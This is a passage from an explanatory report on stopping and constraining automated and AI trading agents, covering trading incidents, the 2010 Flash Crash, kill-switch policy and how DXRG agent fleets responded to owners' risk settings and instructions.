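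AllPath now displays the two times separately. It labels an order "fill pending" only while it is still checking with the broker, and "status unconfirmed" after that. Zhang credits the operator with finding this mistake in one list, but in the other credits the review before release and adds that the first fix was incomplete.

The agent also recorded five orders that never existed. It had tried to trade options while the market was closed, and the broker's system returned a code that normally means success, but no order number, so AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. Every automatic check missed the mistake, and the operator found it by reading the trading journal.

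These orders came from rules that can trigger only once, after which the operator has to reset them by hand. The restriction is meant to prevent duplicate orders, but here it also kept the five rules from resubmitting their orders. AllPath now treats any reply without an order number as an error.

Automatic retries have their own dangers. When a program that AllPath needed for options trading went missing, the software failed 18 times over two and a half hours to close some options before it succeeded. It had already sold the related shares, so the account held only half of a combined position during that time. If one of the failed attempts had reached the broker, the next could have sold the same options again. After an unclear reply, the software should ask the broker whether the order exists before retrying.

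Automatic checks contained some of the live incidents. For instance, when a price feed supplied an invalid previous closing price for a stock, the code rejected it instead of using it in a calculation.

AllPath traded with simulated money, and Zhang doesn't estimate what any of these incidents would have cost. The incidents are still useful evidence about detection, because the operator was often the only person who could notice a problem, and most private customers are in the same position. At a trading firm, colleagues, exchanges and other traders may call when something looks wrong.

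### A transfer that nobody could reverse

On 22 February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token while trying to send about $300 worth. According to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), the agent reported losing about $250,000. Its operator, Nik Pash, puts the loss at about $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a post signed pashpashpash. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), gives $441,000.

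The higher figures are closer to the tokens' market value at the time, but nobody could have sold that many at the market price. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the recipient sold all of them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. The tokens had also cost the operator nothing, because strangers had created the currency in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply.

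According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD entry, the agent misinterpreted a request for a donation. The operator says instead that the agent understood the request but was wrong about how many of its tokens it had just bought.

The trouble began overnight, when the agent's session crashed because a tool's name was longer than the model's provider allowed. Its operator noticed more than six hours later. He couldn't reload the old session, so he started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier conversations. He then told it to carry on as before.

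The agent still had its notes on disk, and the old conversations showed its habit of buying tokens and sending them to people who asked for money. But it had never written down that its wallet already held about 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for the equivalent of $320, the agent bought about $300 worth, checked the balance, mistook the whole 52 million for its new purchase and sent it all. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have shown how many tokens it had bought.

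The operator learned of the transfer when people began contacting him. By then a kill switch could not undo the loss, because a completed transfer on the blockchain can't be reversed. The loss formula doesn't help much either, since a single action caused the whole loss and there was no position left to close.

A mistaken trade is usually easier to repair. Someone who accidentally buys $441,000 of a heavily traded share might be able to sell it at a cost of 0.1%, or $441. Exchanges can also sometimes cancel trades. In August 2013, a software error at Goldman Sachs led to trades in about 1.5 million options contracts within minutes of the market's opening, and the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of them, according to the SEC. The exchanges also had clear rules about which trades they could cancel in Knight's case, the SEC's chair said in a statement reported in CMS's *SEC* (2012).

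Stopping the agent would still have been sensible. The operator at first suspected that someone had manipulated it, and an attacker who had emptied one holding could have taken the rest of the wallet. Instead, he asked the agent about the transfer and let it continue. He was lucky that there was no attacker and that trading fees from the publicity brought the wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

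Safeguards against transfers like this have to be in place beforehand. A $500 limit per transfer, enforced by code outside the model, would have blocked this one while still allowing the agent's usual gifts. A one-hour delay on larger transfers would have given the operator time to cancel. Without such limits, private customers are unlikely to get their money back. Finder reviewed the terms of five American platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

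### Which steps were slow

Diagnosis was slow at both trading firms, while in all three AllPath incidents the slow step was detection. Each case called for a different automatic check:

| Case | Slowest step | Delay | Useful automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Diagnosis, with the router still running | About 45 minutes | Block orders above the account's position limit |
| Tyler Capital | Diagnosis and decision | Almost 30 minutes | Cancel orders after two minutes without monitoring |
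| AllPath: unmonitored strategies | Detection | Days | List every position without a working stop-loss |
| AllPath: wrong fill time | Detection | 17 hours | Take fill times from the broker's records |
| AllPath: orders that never existed | Detection | Not reported | Match every recorded order with the broker's list |
| Lobstar Wilde | None: the transfer was final at once | No time to respond | Reload balances after a restart and cap transfers |

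Detecting a failure and halting trading are the easiest steps to automate if the warning sign is a number that software can compare with a limit. Knight's unmatched trades would have reached their $2 million limit in less than a second at the average rate, and in less than a minute and a half even at a hundredth of that rate. If closing the position had then cost the same 7%, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The account also held other trades, so an automatic block would sometimes have stopped legitimate business, but a false alarm would have had to be very expensive to outweigh a $460 million loss.

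A crashed system can't report its own failure, so a separate program has to detect it. A simple watchdog on another computer could check for a signal from the agent every five minutes and call the operator's phone if two signals in a row are missing. This would have caught Lobstar Wilde's crash within about ten minutes, but not AllPath's unmonitored strategies, because AllPath's software was running normally and had nothing to watch.

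Diagnosis is harder to automate, but its speed matters less once trading has stopped. Firms can make the decision to stop faster by writing down who may stop a system and in what circumstances, as Tyler Capital did. At Knight, the people closest to the fault were technology staff, so they needed to be authorized in advance to disconnect the router. The kill switch also has to work the first time. At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken sale.

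A person usually decides what to do with open positions. A program that sells everything as soon as it detects a fault may get very poor prices, and if the fault is in its own records, it may sell shares it doesn't own. The operator can decide in advance which positions to close first and how much of a discount to accept for a quick sale.

Reconciliation mostly means comparing two lists, so software can do it every few minutes instead of only after an incident. If the agent's records show 500 shares and two open orders but the broker's show 300 shares and one, the software can block new orders until someone has explained the difference. Regular comparison would have caught AllPath's five missing orders and probably the wrong fill time.

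Operators can easily rush a restart because the system seems to be working again. Within minutes of starting a new session, Lobstar Wilde's operator judged from his agent's behavior that it was back to normal, but it was missing information about its money. After a crash, an agent should be able to read the market and its account but not trade or transfer anything until code has loaded its balances, positions and open orders from the broker or the blockchain, and the operator has approved the restart.

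## When does stopping a trading system do harm?

Halting a trading system can cause losses, because some of its orders are meant to reduce risk. A halt can also hurt other traders if the system was one of the few still buying in a falling market. At Knight Capital, however, an earlier halt would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Freezing, cancelling or closing

An operator who stops a system also has to decide what happens to its outstanding orders and its positions. Freezing blocks new orders but leaves existing orders and positions in place, so orders already at the exchange can still trade. Cancelling, which is what a kill switch does, also withdraws those orders. Closing also exits the positions.

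Suppose a program buys $1 million of a fund that tracks a share index and sells short $1 million of futures, contracts whose price follows the same index. The trade is meant to profit from a small price difference between its two halves, or legs. A fall in the market hardly matters, because the short position gains what the fund loses.

The operator stops the program after it has bought all of the fund but sold only $400,000 of the futures. Two orders are still waiting at the exchange. One would sell the remaining $600,000 of futures at just above the current price, and the other is a stop-loss that would sell the fund if it fell 3%. In the table, closing the legs or completing the hedge costs 0.2% of the value traded, except in the first two rows, which ignore trading costs.

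| Operator's choice | Market falls 5% | Market rises 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | −$10,000 | About $0 |
| Cancel both orders | −$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Close both legs at once | −$2,800 | −$2,800 |
| Sell the missing $600,000 of futures by hand | −$1,200 | −$1,200 |

Cancelling leaves $600,000 of the fund unhedged and removes the stop-loss. Freezing works well if the market rises, because the waiting futures order fills and completes the hedge. If the market falls, that order never fills. The stop-loss sells the fund at a $30,000 loss while the futures gain $20,000, and the account then holds only the short position, which will lose money if the market recovers. If the stop-loss were just a rule in the program, as in AllPath, freezing would disable it too.

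Completing the hedge by hand costs least at first, although closing both legs later would cost another $4,000. It requires the operator to know exactly what the account holds. If the system's own records are wrong, a new order could increase the imbalance, so it is safer to cancel all waiting orders and ask the broker for the true positions. Cancelling is also right when the waiting orders may be mistakes, as at Citigroup.

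Closing looks cheap here only because trading costs are low. If trading cost more than about 2.1% of the value traded, closing would lose more than holding the unhedged position through a 5% fall. Trading costs can rise that far in a crash, when many firms are selling and others have stopped the systems that would normally buy.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016). No news explained the fall. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

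Traders were already nervous about European government debt. Standing orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

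The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then, standing buy orders had dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The worst was still to come for individual shares. At about 2:45, automated systems paused at many market makers, which are firms that continuously offer to buy and to sell and earn the difference between their two prices. These systems pause when prices move past a preset threshold, so that people can check what is happening before the systems resume. Staff had to judge whether the prices were errors, how close their firms were to their risk limits, and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe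 they hadn't yet heard about.

The firms also worried that the exchanges would cancel one side of a purchase and resale but not the other. Suppose a share is worth $40 before the crash, and a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $12 and resells them at $30, for an apparent profit of $18,000. The exchanges later cancel the purchase, which was 70% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 25% below. The firm now owes 1,000 shares, and if it buys them at $40, it loses $10,000. During the crash, no firm could know which trades would stand, because the exchanges agreed on a cut-off of 60% only after the market closed.

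Some market makers stayed but offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and many withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could cover only some of the shares they usually traded.

Where the real buyers had left, sell orders reached stub quotes, which firms post far from the market price only to meet a duty to quote. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Private investors' stop-loss orders helped push prices down. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of share volume still traded within 10% of the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled all of the more than 20,000 trades that were at least 60% away from it.

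The mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. Halting it at 2:41 would probably have helped, because it was adding to the selling. Many of the systems that did stop, however, had been supplying buy orders.

### Did checks on price data deepen the crash?

Some systems paused because their data feeds did not match. Trading firms buy fast price feeds directly from each exchange and check them against a slower public feed that combines prices from all the exchanges. Min and Borch explain that the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were about 0.008 seconds late on average that afternoon, while its public data were more than 20 seconds late for several stocks.

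Suppose a system pauses whenever its two price feeds differ by more than 1%, and one feed runs 20 seconds behind the other. If a share moves 0.1% in a minute, the delay creates a gap of about 0.03% and the system keeps trading. If the share falls 5% in a minute, the gap is about 1.7% and the system pauses, even though its fast feed is correct. Every firm with a similar check would pause at about the same time, when buyers are most needed.

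CFTC and SEC staff concluded that these data-driven pauses didn't play "a dominant role" in the crash, but later researchers suspect they mattered more. Aldrich and colleagues found another data problem, in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. Trades outside the exchanges made up 18% of the fund's volume that day, and from 2:42:45 some of them reached the public feed late. The rules allowed 90 seconds for reporting, so for about three and a half minutes these trades weren't marked as old, and the feed alternated between current and outdated prices. The highest and lowest prices were more than $0.50 apart in 878 quarter-second intervals that day, compared with only six on 33 other days combined.

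They suggest that market makers may have noticed this and sensibly withdrawn. They also question whether the five-second halt caused the recovery, because prices seem to have kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. Prices began to recover only when the late reports also briefly stopped, so the halt may have helped indirectly by interrupting the trades behind those reports.

Aldrich and colleagues put the start of the steep fall at about 2:42, some 45 seconds before the late reports appeared, so the reports may have deepened the crash but probably didn't start it. The feed began to label late trades correctly only at 2:46:18, about half a minute after prices had turned. The researchers call these findings preliminary and accept that frantic trading may have caused the delays. They agree with the regulators that the main cause of the crash was a huge sell order in a nervous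 market.

The regulators' staff also described price-triggered pauses and withdrawals as part of the collapse in individual shares, so the two sides are closer than they may seem. It is still unclear how much the data checks added, and nobody can rerun the day without them to find out.

The market also lost arbitrageurs, who keep prices aligned by buying where a share is cheap and selling where it is more expensive. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents suggestive evidence that a breakdown in arbitrage can cause a crash. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. Suppose three exchanges each have buyers for 10,000 shares. Someone selling 25,000 shares on one exchange can in effect reach the buyers on all three through arbitrageurs, but without arbitrageurs would run out of buyers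 after 10,000 shares.

A simple simulation by Aldrich and colleagues illustrates how withdrawals could make a market fragile. Ordinary traders place buy and sell orders at random, while two fast traders sell after a quick fall in the price and buy after a quick rise. The researchers varied how often the ordinary traders got a turn, and counted a crash whenever the price moved more than 5%, up or down, within about a minute:

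| Share of turns taken by ordinary traders | Runs with a crash | Runs with a crash when ordinary traders lean towards selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

Crashes became common long before the ordinary traders disappeared. But the fast traders follow a crude rule meant to represent firms that profit from rapid falls, so these percentages aren't estimates for a real market.

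### Two theories of accidents

Min and Borch interpret the crash with two older theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. The first, normal accident theory, comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means each part feeds straight into the next, so people have little time to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact unexpectedly.

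Electronic markets fit this description well. Thousands of traders respond to the same orders, and a price change in Chicago futures reaches the share exchanges in New Jersey within milliseconds. The automatic pauses of 2010 were safety devices, and they interacted in a way no single firm had planned.

High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighters, and attributed these groups' long records of safe work to good organisation. People in such organisations look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, and pay close attention to daily operations. They also prepare to recover from surprises, and in an emergency they defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. Tyler Capital's response to its severed cables is an example from trading.

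However, researchers chose these organisations because they had few accidents, so it is hard to tell whether organisations with more accidents had the same habits. Most were also public bodies without competitors, whereas a trading firm gives up profit whenever it stops.

Both theories mostly treat an organisation in isolation. Min and Borch argue that this is a serious gap when firms' systems react to each other all day. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. Min and Borch conclude that more careful firms would probably make crashes rarer, but that this care can make a crash worse if many firms stop trading at the same time.

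Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy $1 million of a share. One of them sees a strange price and puts the chance of bad data at 5%. If it keeps trading, it will earn $2,000 if the data are good and lose $100,000 if they are bad. That is an average loss of $3,100, so it is right to stop. If only that firm stops, $9 million of buy orders remain. If all ten make the same calculation and stop, someone trying to sell $3 million of the share will find no buyers.

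Stop-loss orders can set off a similar chain. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $97, which triggers one firm's stop-loss order. The sale pushes the price to $95. That triggers a second firm's order, which pushes the price to $93, and that triggers a third, which pushes it to $91. Each order protects its owner, but together they turn a $3 fall into a $9 one. The firms can't foresee this because stop-loss orders stay hidden until the price reaches them.

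The interviews are good evidence of how firms protect themselves. The claim that this protection can destabilise a market rests mostly on a disputed interpretation of one event, the Flash Crash. Min and Borch also cite estimates of about fourteen smaller flash crashes every trading day. These go largely unnoticed, which suggests that markets usually recover from them without much harm.

### Pausing the market or keeping firms in it

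A market-wide pause stops buyers and sellers at the same time, so it doesn't leave the market short of buyers, as stops by individual firms can. It also gives people time to check whether prices are real. The five-second halt in Chicago may have worked this way. The New York Stock Exchange's pauses in individual shares, which began earlier, didn't calm the market, perhaps because traders could send their orders to other exchanges.

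Pausing only one market can also leave a two-leg trade half finished. If futures trading stops while the fund keeps trading, a program like the one above can buy the fund but can't sell the futures against it. Pauses therefore need coordination across linked markets. After the crash, US regulators strengthened their circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far too quickly.

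Another remedy is to require market makers to stay in the market. Min and Borch found that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives required them to be present for only 50% of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement and excused market makers altogether in extreme volatility. Under either rule, a firm could be absent for the whole of a 20-minute crash.

A duty to quote achieves little unless it also covers price and size. In 2010, market makers met their duty with stub quotes far from the market price, which allowed Accenture to trade at a cent. A better rule might require quotes for at least 500 shares within 2% of the last price. It would still need an exception for firms with faulty systems, so that a firm like Knight would not have to keep a malfunctioning router trading.

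Continuing to trade can also be expensive. Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor once had to buy in falling markets and sometimes lost heavily, and critics worried that some abused their position. The few specialists who remained in 2010 are thought to have eased some of that year's market turmoil.

Firms could also withdraw gradually. If the ten market makers in the example cut their orders to a quarter, they would still offer to buy $2.5 million in total, enough for most of the $3 million sale. Each would have only $250,000 at risk while it checked its data. Staggered thresholds could have a similar effect. If five firms pause after a 3% fall and the other five after 6%, half the buyers remain while the price falls from the first threshold to the second.

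But the firms that stay longest take the largest losses, so each firm has a reason to choose the earlier threshold, and an exchange or regulator would probably have to enforce the arrangement. The idea also needs testing in realistic simulations. A partial halt makes most sense when a firm doubts the market's prices. A firm whose own system is faulty should stop sending orders completely.

### The Bank of England and AI kill switches

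A private agent with $10,000 is too small to disturb a large market by stopping, but thousands of agents running on the same model might disturb it if they stopped together. In 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of market-wide controls for such trading.

In April, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that the Bank of England was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would include herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once.

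In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said agents could amplify price swings in a stressed market if they responded in similar ways to the same trigger. The Bank of England was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding.

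Breeden said that this work "can also explore" whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question and gave no design or timetable. Seers (2026), reporting on the speech, listed such controls among the measures "under consideration", which makes them sound closer to policy than they were.

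A kill switch that stopped only AI agents could make a crash better or worse, depending on whether the agents were selling more than they were buying. Suppose a market has $10 million of sell orders and $7 million of buy orders, which leaves a $3 million shortfall in buying. If AI agents placed $6 million of the sell orders and $4 million of the buy orders, removing them would cut the shortfall to $1 million. If they placed $2 million of the sell orders and $5 million of the buy orders, removing them would double the shortfall to $6 million.

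Whoever controlled the switch would therefore need to know which orders came from AI agents. A 2013 German law already lets regulators trace a trading decision to a particular algorithm, according to Min and Borch, but sorting orders during a crash is harder than tracing them afterwards. Using the switch would also leave the agents' positions open, some only half hedged, and the agents' owners might then all try to sell by hand.

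## How do the risk settings people choose affect an agent's trading?

Stopping an agent in a crash is less of a problem if its positions are small relative to the capital behind them. The owner largely determines their relative size beforehand, through settings and written instructions.

### Why more leverage can mean less growth

If an investment earns more than the cost of borrowing, more leverage makes an account grow faster only up to a point. A common approximation for long-run growth is:

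g = μL − σ²L²/2

L is leverage, μ is the expected yearly return above the financing cost, σ is the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns), and g is the account's yearly growth above that financing cost. With μ = 8% and σ = 20%, the formula gives:

| Leverage | Expected return (μL) | Volatility penalty (σ²L²/2) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 24% | 18% | 6% |
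| 4 | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | −10% |

Doubling leverage can more than double a loss because gains and losses compound. If a $10,000 account gains 20% and then loses 20%, it ends at $9,600. At 2 times leverage, it gains 40% and then loses 40%, ending at $8,400, a loss four times as large.

The expected return can be high even when most accounts lose money. Suppose many people each hold the investment in the table at 5 times leverage for ten years. Ignoring interest, their average wealth grows to about 55 times the starting amount because a few of them become very rich, but the median account shrinks to 37% of its starting value. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, argues that this average is the wrong guide for an investor, who has only one account and can't go back and start again.

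Growth is highest when leverage is μ/σ², which is 2 in this example. In practice nobody knows μ precisely, and an owner who overestimates it will choose too much leverage and lose growth. If μ is actually 4% instead of 8%, leverage of 2 produces no growth, and the best choice would have been 1.

The formula also assumes that the investor trades continuously to keep leverage constant, pays no trading costs, and never faces a sudden jump in price. *Leverage efficiency* (Peters and Adamou, 2011, updated 2017) tested it on the S&P 500 from 1955 to 2017, with daily adjustments. The best leverage was 1.17 without trading costs and 1.00 with realistic costs and borrowing rates. The formula fitted the data well at moderate leverage but failed badly at the extremes. Anyone with leverage of 4.89 or more would have lost everything on 19 October 1987, when the index fell by 20.47%, whereas the formula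 predicts only a gradual decline.

### DXRG's two fleets

The best records of how owners' settings affect language-model agents come from DXRG's two fleets. DXRG built both platforms and its staff wrote both papers, so they had an interest in showing that platform design matters. They still report that most owners in the first fleet lost money and that the second fleet lost money overall.

The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Its 3,505 vaults (accounts on a blockchain) held their owners' real ether, a cryptocurrency, which the agents used to buy and sell 12 newly created tokens without leverage. All the agents used the same Qwen model. *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* (Willison, 2025) recorded the model's release on 25 July 2025. Only 16.2% of the vaults finished in profit.

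Owners could pause their agent, close it out or withdraw ether. At the launch, DXRG described the ether as "withdrawable anytime" and warned that agents might act unpredictably. But ether that the agent had already spent on tokens could be withdrawn only after selling those tokens, at a fee of 2.3%. The agent could trade but could not withdraw funds or change its own settings.

The second fleet, DXAP, traded about 100 perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date. Barton and colleagues cover the period from 8 June to 15 August 2026, when about 100 agents were active at a time. Most used paper accounts, but the record also includes 5,035 real-money trades by six users, worth between $14 and $2,000 each. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the model qwen3.7-plus.

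Owners in both fleets had the same five sliders, each from 1 to 5. The sliders covered how often the agent traded, how much risk it took, how large its trades were, how long it held positions, and how widely it diversified. Owners could also write instructions in ordinary language, each with a priority and an expiry date.

In the first fleet, the sliders mostly worked as intended. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded on 2.8% of their turns and those at the highest on 16.8%. Across the range of the trade-size slider, a typical purchase rose from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%.

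The software passed the slider settings to the model as text, so their wording affected how agents traded. Barton and colleagues describe an early prompt that gave each activity level a minimum share of turns on which the agent should do nothing. The model treated these rough minimums as targets, and agents at level 5 traded less (8.3% of turns) than those at level 3 (10.7%). When comparative wording replaced the numbers, agents at higher levels traded more, as intended. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly a third, and kept trading to get back to that share.

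### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

In DXAP, each step up the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, so an agent at level 5 used about 1.7 more leverage than a similar agent at level 1. When owners specified a leverage figure in their instructions, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

Market conditions made almost no difference. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving in the 24 hours before the agent opened the position:

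| Market before entry | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Ended in liquidation | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

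At 5 times leverage, a typical hourly move changes the value of the collateral by about 1.5% in the calmest group of markets and 8.8% in the most volatile. An agent in the most volatile markets would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9 to face the same hourly swings as in the calmest. Instead, the agents kept the same leverage and took somewhat larger positions.

These figures describe the leverage on individual positions, not on whole accounts. Each position had its own collateral, so in a $10,000 account, a $5,000 position at 5 times leverage put $1,000 at risk, and a liquidation left the other $9,000 untouched. For that account, L in the growth formula is 0.5. The fleet's median L was about 0.1.

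Leverage couldn't have made this fleet profitable, because the agents showed no ability to predict prices. They lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July, and would still have lost $148,000 if trading had been free. When μ is negative, more leverage always lowers growth under the growth formula. With μ = −2% and σ = 20%, growth is −4% at leverage of 1 and −60% at 5.

### Most liquidations came from one combination of settings

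Of the 6,400 positions, 205 ended in liquidation, and they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions. Barton and colleagues found that 128 of the liquidations (62%) came from agents that used a momentum strategy, which bets that recent price moves will continue, and had the trading-frequency slider set to 5. Agents with this combination held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

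The difference isn't due to a single agent or a single day. The 128 liquidations came from a combination of settings that 70 agents used, and the difference remained large when DXRG compared positions opened on the same days. None of the 411 momentum positions with the frequency slider below 5 were liquidated.

The frequency slider isn't meant to control risk, but it mattered a lot, possibly because agents accept worse opportunities when they are under pressure to trade often. Across the fleet, agents opened positions just after a price rise of more than 0.75% in an hour about two and a half times as often as they would have if they had picked moments at random. These rises didn't tend to continue, and the agents' choices did slightly worse over the next hour than random ones would have.

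But owners chose their own settings, and those who wanted a momentum agent that traded as often as possible may also have written more aggressive instructions, so lowering the slider on those agents might have prevented fewer liquidations than the comparison suggests. The combination is still a useful warning sign, and a platform that looked only at the risk slider would miss it.

### Stating the danger without acting on it

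DXRG tried to make its agents more careful by requiring them to calculate the liquidation distance before opening a position. The liquidation distance is how far the price can move against the position before the exchange closes it. Agents stated it on only 45% of the turns on which they opened positions, and they chose the same position sizes whether they stated it or not.

Positions where the agent stated the distance ended in liquidation more often (5.8%) than positions where it didn't (1.2%). Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to state the distance when they already intended to trade aggressively, so the difference doesn't show that calculating it made them reckless.

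The requirement to state the liquidation distance failed because nothing tied that number to the size of the order. At 5 times leverage, the liquidation distance is a little under 20% in any market. That is about 65 typical hourly moves in the least volatile group of positions but only 11 in the most volatile, so an agent can state the distance correctly in both groups and still take far more risk in the most volatile one. Code outside the model could tie the two together by requiring a distance of at least 30 typical hourly moves, which would limit leverage in the most volatile group to about 1.9 times, whatever the model wrote.

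DXRG also tested whether a small language model could recognise dangerous orders. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of orders, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a statistical model that used ordinary market and account data. The language model had an advantage only after reading the order itself, so it is more useful for checking finished orders than for warning the agent beforehand. About eight out of nine flagged orders didn't end in liquidation, so sending every flagged order to the owner would probably cause alert fatigue. Automatically reducing the size of flagged orders seems more practical.

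### What a fixed stop and target recovered

Exits that don't depend on the agent's judgement helped more. A rule that closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points, or $19.50 on a $5,000 position. DXRG's uncertainty range for that improvement is 21 to 57 basis points.

Most of the gain came from avoiding liquidations, where the rule would have saved an average of 717 basis points. At 5 times leverage, a 2% stop-loss costs 10% of the collateral, while a liquidation costs nearly all of it.

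The rule also helped with ordinary positions, because the agents were bad at keeping gains. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours of entry, yet almost half of these closed at a loss. Some of the favourable moves probably came after the position had closed, since agents typically held one for only about two hours.

The 2% stop, like the agents' leverage, did not adjust for volatility. In the most volatile markets, 2% is only slightly larger than a typical hourly move, so a position can easily hit the stop by chance. Even so, a wider stop made results worse by 69 basis points on average in the most volatile quarter of positions.

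The gain would be less certain with real money. In a fast fall, a real stop order may sell well below its trigger, which would reduce the gain. But the real exchange would also liquidate positions earlier, which would increase it.

A stop also protects a position only if the software places it. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no stop, because the software had reached its quota of triggers and didn't try again. Sending the purchase and its stop as a single instruction prevents the agent from opening an unprotected position.

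### When instructions and sliders disagree

An owner's slider setting can conflict with their written instructions, for example when they set activity to 1 but write "never miss a rally". The two fleets handled these conflicts in opposite ways.

In the first fleet, agents mostly followed the slider when it conflicted with their instructions. At the lowest activity setting, agents with insistent instructions to trade did so on 3.95% of their turns, compared with 2.8% for all agents at that setting. At about 300 turns a day, that is 12 trades instead of 8, still far below the 50 or so that agents at the highest setting made. In DXAP, agents often followed their instructions instead and traded much more often than the slider allowed.

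The order of the text in the prompt can decide such conflicts by accident. The first fleet's prompt told the model to give urgent, high-priority instructions precedence over the sliders. In testing before the launch, however, this exception came after the guidance on how often to trade, and that guidance still accounted for 68.6% of the turns on which agents held back. DXRG had to move the exception ahead of the guidance.

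Either order of priority can be reasonable, but the owner needs to know which one applies. Barton and colleagues note that users read the sliders as commitments. If an owner relies on a limit of five trades a day, code should count the trades and reject the sixth, just as the first fleet's software rejected trades above the maximum size.

Deleting an instruction doesn't always end its influence. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had already deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. DXRG treats this as a memory problem. The agents kept notes from turn to turn, and a strategy can remain in those notes after it is deleted from the settings. An owner who deletes "buy every dip" may therefore wrongly believe that the agent has stopped doing it. The platform should remove the strategy from the agent's notes at the same time, and check that the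 agent no longer cites it when making later trades.

### Describing risk in words

Researchers outside DXRG have also found that written descriptions of risk tolerance do not reliably control how an agent trades. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted two existing market simulators in which a language model plays an investor. The experiment kept the market and the account fixed and changed only the description of the investor, in five steps from very willing to take risks to very cautious. The model made ten decisions at each step for each of three types of investor.

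Orders generally became smaller as the descriptions became more cautious. But in five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, at least one step towards caution made the average order larger. In one case, it rose from 0.26% of the investor's wealth under the second most cautious description to 2.10% under the most cautious. Rewording a description without changing its meaning also affected the decisions. In 44% of comparisons, the effect was larger than the usual variation between repeated runs.

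When Cao and colleagues replaced the description with a number in a formula that calculated the order size, every step towards caution made orders smaller. This was expected because they designed the formula to work that way, and such predictability is the advantage of using a formula. They tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, and larger models may follow descriptions more consistently.

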